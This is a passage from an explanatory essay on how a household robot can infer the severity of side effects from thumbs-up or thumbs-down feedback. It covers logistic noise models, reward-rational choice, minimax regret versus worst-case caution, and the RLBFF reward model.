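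Severity is also harder to recover when damage happens only sometimes. Suppose the robot knocks the vase over one time in five when it squeezes past, and the expected harm is equivalent to 4 steps. A trainer who approves or disapproves of the plan in advance reveals only that average. The same answers would fit an owner who minds a broken vase as much as 20 steps, or one who doesn't mind the breakage but minds every close pass as much as 4 steps. If better wheels reduce the risk to one in fifty, the expected harm falls to 0.4 steps for the first owner and stays at 4 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards depend on what an action leads to, and the data reveal only the average over outcomes, the learned reward can be almost arbitrarily wrong wherever the chances differ from those in training. The robot should therefore ask about a broken vase as well as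 the route that may break it.

### How often the trainer objects

The halving search relies on every answer being right. If the trainer mistakenly gives a thumbs-down in the table's first row, the search continues between 20 and 40, and later correct answers lead it to a harm between 20 and 21 for the rug. Asking each question several times would guard against this, and the share of thumbs-downs may also indicate severity.

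A common model makes the chance of a thumbs-down a logistic function of the harm H minus the avoidance cost c, the extra steps of the best harmless route:

P(thumbs-down) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(H − c))).

The parameter β is the trainer's reliability. At β = 0 the trainer answers at random, and as β grows the trainer objects whenever H > c and approves whenever H < c. With β = 1, the model predicts:

| Accident | Extra steps for the detour | Harm minus avoidance cost | Chance of a thumbs-down |
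|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Rug | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Rug | 8 | −3 | 5% |
| Vase | 3 | 17 | all but 1 in 24 million |

The robot can turn this round. If the trainer objects with frequency p, then

H − c = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

With β = 1, a disapproval rate of 60% implies a gap of about 0.4 steps, and a rate of 98% implies a gap of about 3.9. In the original house, the harms would be about 3.4 and 6.9.

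The estimate becomes more sensitive to single answers as the thumbs-down rate approaches 100%, so the worst side effects are measured least precisely. With 50 answers, a change from 30 thumbs-downs to 31 raises the estimated gap from 0.41 to 0.49, while a change from 48 to 49 raises it from 3.2 to 3.9. With 50 out of 50 there is no finite estimate, because a larger harm always fits slightly better. The robot can still calculate a lower limit. If ten broken vases all got thumbs-downs, a harm below about 4 would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. A hundred thumbs-downs for a hundred broken vases raise that limit only to about 6.5, when each vase is worth 20 steps.

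A longer detour makes the answers informative again. If avoiding the vase takes 20 extra steps, the trainer objects about half the time. Comparing detours of different lengths also lets the robot estimate the trainer's reliability, β. The robot can't distinguish a gap of 2 with β = 1 from a gap of 20 with β = 0.1 using only an objection rate of 88%. But suppose the rate for the rug falls from 88% to 5% as the detour grows from 3 extra steps to 8. Then ln(p / (1 − p)) falls from about 2 to about −3. A drop of 5 over 5 steps gives β = 1, and the line through these two points crosses zero at 5 steps, which is the rug's true severity.

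Under this model, a trainer's mistakes are informative. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free choices between two stretches of behaviour show only which one is better. Choices with logistic noise also show by how much, because people make more mistakes when the two are close in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

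The calculation would be wrong if the trainer were equally reliable whatever the stakes, as Advise, whose counts measure only certainty, assumes. A trainer who is right 80% of the time would object to 80% of rug crossings and 80% of broken vases in the original house. A robot using the logistic formula with β = 1 would then estimate a harm of about 4.4 for both. Varying the detour would expose the error, because this trainer's objection rate stays at 80% until the detour becomes too long and then drops to 20%. In both models the rate passes 50% where the extra steps equal the harm, so that point is safer evidence of severity than any single rate.

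### What the trainer compares the action with

The formula assumes that the trainer compares the robot's route with the detour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general framework that makes such assumptions explicit. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each linked to something the robot could do. The person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β · r), where r is the reward of the linked behaviour.

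For thumbs, the options are +1 and −1. Jeon and colleagues link +1 to what the robot did and −1 to what the person expected it to do, because studies show that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. The probability of a thumbs-down is then

exp(β · r(expected)) / (exp(β · r(expected)) + exp(β · r(actual))).

If the robot crossed the rug and the person expected the detour, r(actual) is −4 − H_rug and r(expected) is −4 − c. Substituting these values gives the logistic formula above, and letting β grow without limit gives the inequality H_rug > c.

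The formula changes with the trainer's expectations. A trainer who is used to seeing the robot break the vase compares −4 − H_rug with −24 and will almost certainly approve of the crossing, as under the advantage reading. A trainer who objects to damage as such compares the crossing with the same walk without the dirt, so the difference is H_rug alone and does not depend on the length of the detour.

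Jeon and colleagues warn that an assumed set of options may be wrong, which would make the inferred reward worse. Suppose the robot assumes that the trainer is comparing the crossing with the original 7-step detour, when the trainer is comparing it with yesterday's broken vase. The robot takes the thumbs-up as evidence that H_rug is below 3, although the true harm is 5.

The framework also covers feedback other than a thumbs up or down. Someone who switches the robot off on its way to the vase gives up the delivery, so to them breaking the vase must be worse than not getting the cup, which is a higher threshold than 3 extra steps. Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses, since someone who uses the off switch has decided against a milder response.

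The robot can use the same model to choose the next question with the highest expected information gain. It would learn almost nothing from asking again about the vase and the 3-step detour, because it can already predict the answer. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### A test that separates the readings

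Each reading predicts a different pattern of answers when researchers change what the trainer might compare the action with. They could ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the same rug crossing each time, varying first the length of the detour and then the robot's earlier behaviour. The table gives the predictions for a trainer with the harms from the example, taking the reward reading to mean that the trainer objects to any damage. The two habits are those of the early robot, which takes the vase route in 80% of deliveries, and the later robot, which takes the detour in 90%.

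| Extra steps for the detour | Robot's usual route | Reward reading | Advantage reading | Optimal-action reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Vase | Down | Up | Down |
| 3 | Detour | Down | Down | Down |
| 8 | Vase | Down | Up | Up |
| 8 | Detour | Down | Up | Up |

If changing the detour's length and changing the robot's usual route both leave the trainer's rating the same, the trainer is marking damage. If the rating changes with the detour's length but never with the robot's usual route, the trainer is comparing the robot's action with the best route. If the rating changes with the robot's usual route while the detour adds 3 steps, the trainer is judging by advantage. Varying only the length would not distinguish the last two cases, because both the advantage and the optimal-action readings predict a changed rating for a robot that usually takes the detour.

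The experiment with the three virtual dogs varied earlier behaviour and found that it mattered, but it didn't vary how long a detour it took to avoid the forbidden cells. A full test would have to vary the detour's length and make sure participants know it. It would also need many participants or repeated answers, because even a trainer who follows the optimal-action reading would approve of the crossing about 12% of the time when the detour adds 3 steps, if the logistic model holds with β = 1.

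The result determines whether severity can be recovered from yes-or-no answers. A trainer who objects to any damage gives the crossing a thumbs-down however long the detour is, so varying the detour doesn't narrow the range, and the robot has to ask about the threshold directly. With a trainer who judges by advantage, the halving search works if the robot keeps taking the detour between questions. The trainer then compares each crossing with the detour, as a trainer who has the best route in mind does.

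### Assuming the worst

A robot that has received only one thumbs-down has to assume some level of severity until it gets more answers. It can assume the worst. Anand and Saisubramanian do this by labelling a plain disapproval as severe, though annotated approval lets the trainer correct the label. The labels that Chirra and colleagues use for long stretches of behaviour also lead to excess caution, but only about whether a step does any damage.

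The argument for assuming the worst is that breaking an heirloom is permanent, whereas a needless detour only wastes some steps until the robot learns better. If the robot instead assumed the smallest harm consistent with a thumbs-down, just over 3, it would break the vase whenever the detour added 8 steps, and its owner would lose the equivalent of 12 steps each time.

The argument against assuming the worst is that the robot will take detours that aren't worth the extra steps. Suppose harms can be at most 40, and the rug has one thumbs-down from the original house. A robot that assumes the worst will walk up to 40 extra steps to keep the rug clean. It wastes 3 steps on every delivery with the 12-step detour, and 25 with a detour that adds 30 steps. Because it never crosses the rug, it can't learn that the harm is smaller unless it asks.

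Regan and Boutilier compare this kind of caution with minimax regret. Regret is how much less the agent achieves than it could have if it had known the true rewards, and the rule minimizes the largest possible regret. In the example, walking c extra steps wastes up to c − 3 if the harm is just above 3, while crossing the rug loses up to 40 − c if the harm is 40. The two losses are equal at c = 21.5, so the robot accepts detours of up to 21 extra steps. Its largest possible loss is 18 steps, compared with almost 37 for the robot that assumes the worst. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, minimax-regret policies also came much closer to the best achievable value than worst-case policies did.

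Both rules depend on the upper limit of 40. If the designer raises it to 4,000, a robot that follows minimax regret will walk 2,001 extra steps for a rug worth 5. If the designer sets the limit too low, such as 10 for a vase worth 20, even the worst-case penalty is too small. More answers about the rug would soon reduce the influence of the designer's choice. One thumbs-up with the 12-step detour lowers the upper limit from 40 to 8, and the worst-case robot then accepts at most 8 extra steps.

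### A reward that measures confidence

Some recent systems for training language models turn yes-or-no judgements into a reward of varying size, which could look like a measure of severity. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, the name stands for Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback. The method starts from people's written comments on a language model's responses. Another language model extracts principles from these comments, each with a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". A reward model then learns to predict whether a given response satisfies a given principle, and its reward is

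log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If P(Yes) is p and P(No) is 1 − p, this equals ln(p / (1 − p)), the same expression that gave the gap between harm and avoidance cost. As before, a probability of 60% gives 0.4 and 98% gives 3.9. But here p is the model's confidence that the response satisfies the principle, as Wang and colleagues say, whereas in the logistic model p was the share of occasions when a trainer objects.

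Suppose such a model scored the delivery robot by the principle "leaves the house undamaged". A single muddy footprint in plain view would get a strongly negative reward, because the model has high confidence that it is damage. A possible hairline crack in an heirloom would get a reward near 0, because the model has little confidence either way about whether the crack is there. A broken vase and a dirty rug would score about the same if both were obvious.

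Wang and colleagues remove further information about degree when they prepare their data. They drop the 13.8% of verdicts that were "partially", since it is unclear how much of a principle a partial success fulfils. They also keep a principle only if all of a response's annotators mentioned something similar. They prefer two answers to a five-point scale because people disagree about what a 3 or a 4 means. These are sensible choices for their purpose. Their quick version scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models recognise the better response, while a standard reward model trained on similar preference data scored 78.5.

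The size of the reward still matters in training. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, responses with p above 0.99 had over four times as much influence on an update as those with p between 0.1 and 0.9. For the version that reasons before it answers, they also set the reward to −50 if "Yes" or "No" is not among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, partly because their software reports no more than 20. If a side-effect learner treated these rewards as measures of harm, it would try hardest to avoid the damage it was most certain about.

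A principle could, however, contain a threshold, such as "the damage is worth 8 extra steps to avoid". The reward would then measure how confident the model is that avoiding the damage is worth at least 8 steps. We could ask about 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, and the point where the answer changes from yes to no would bracket the severity, as the detours did. The model would first need training on people's answers to such questions, which training on principles like clarity and accuracy doesn't provide.
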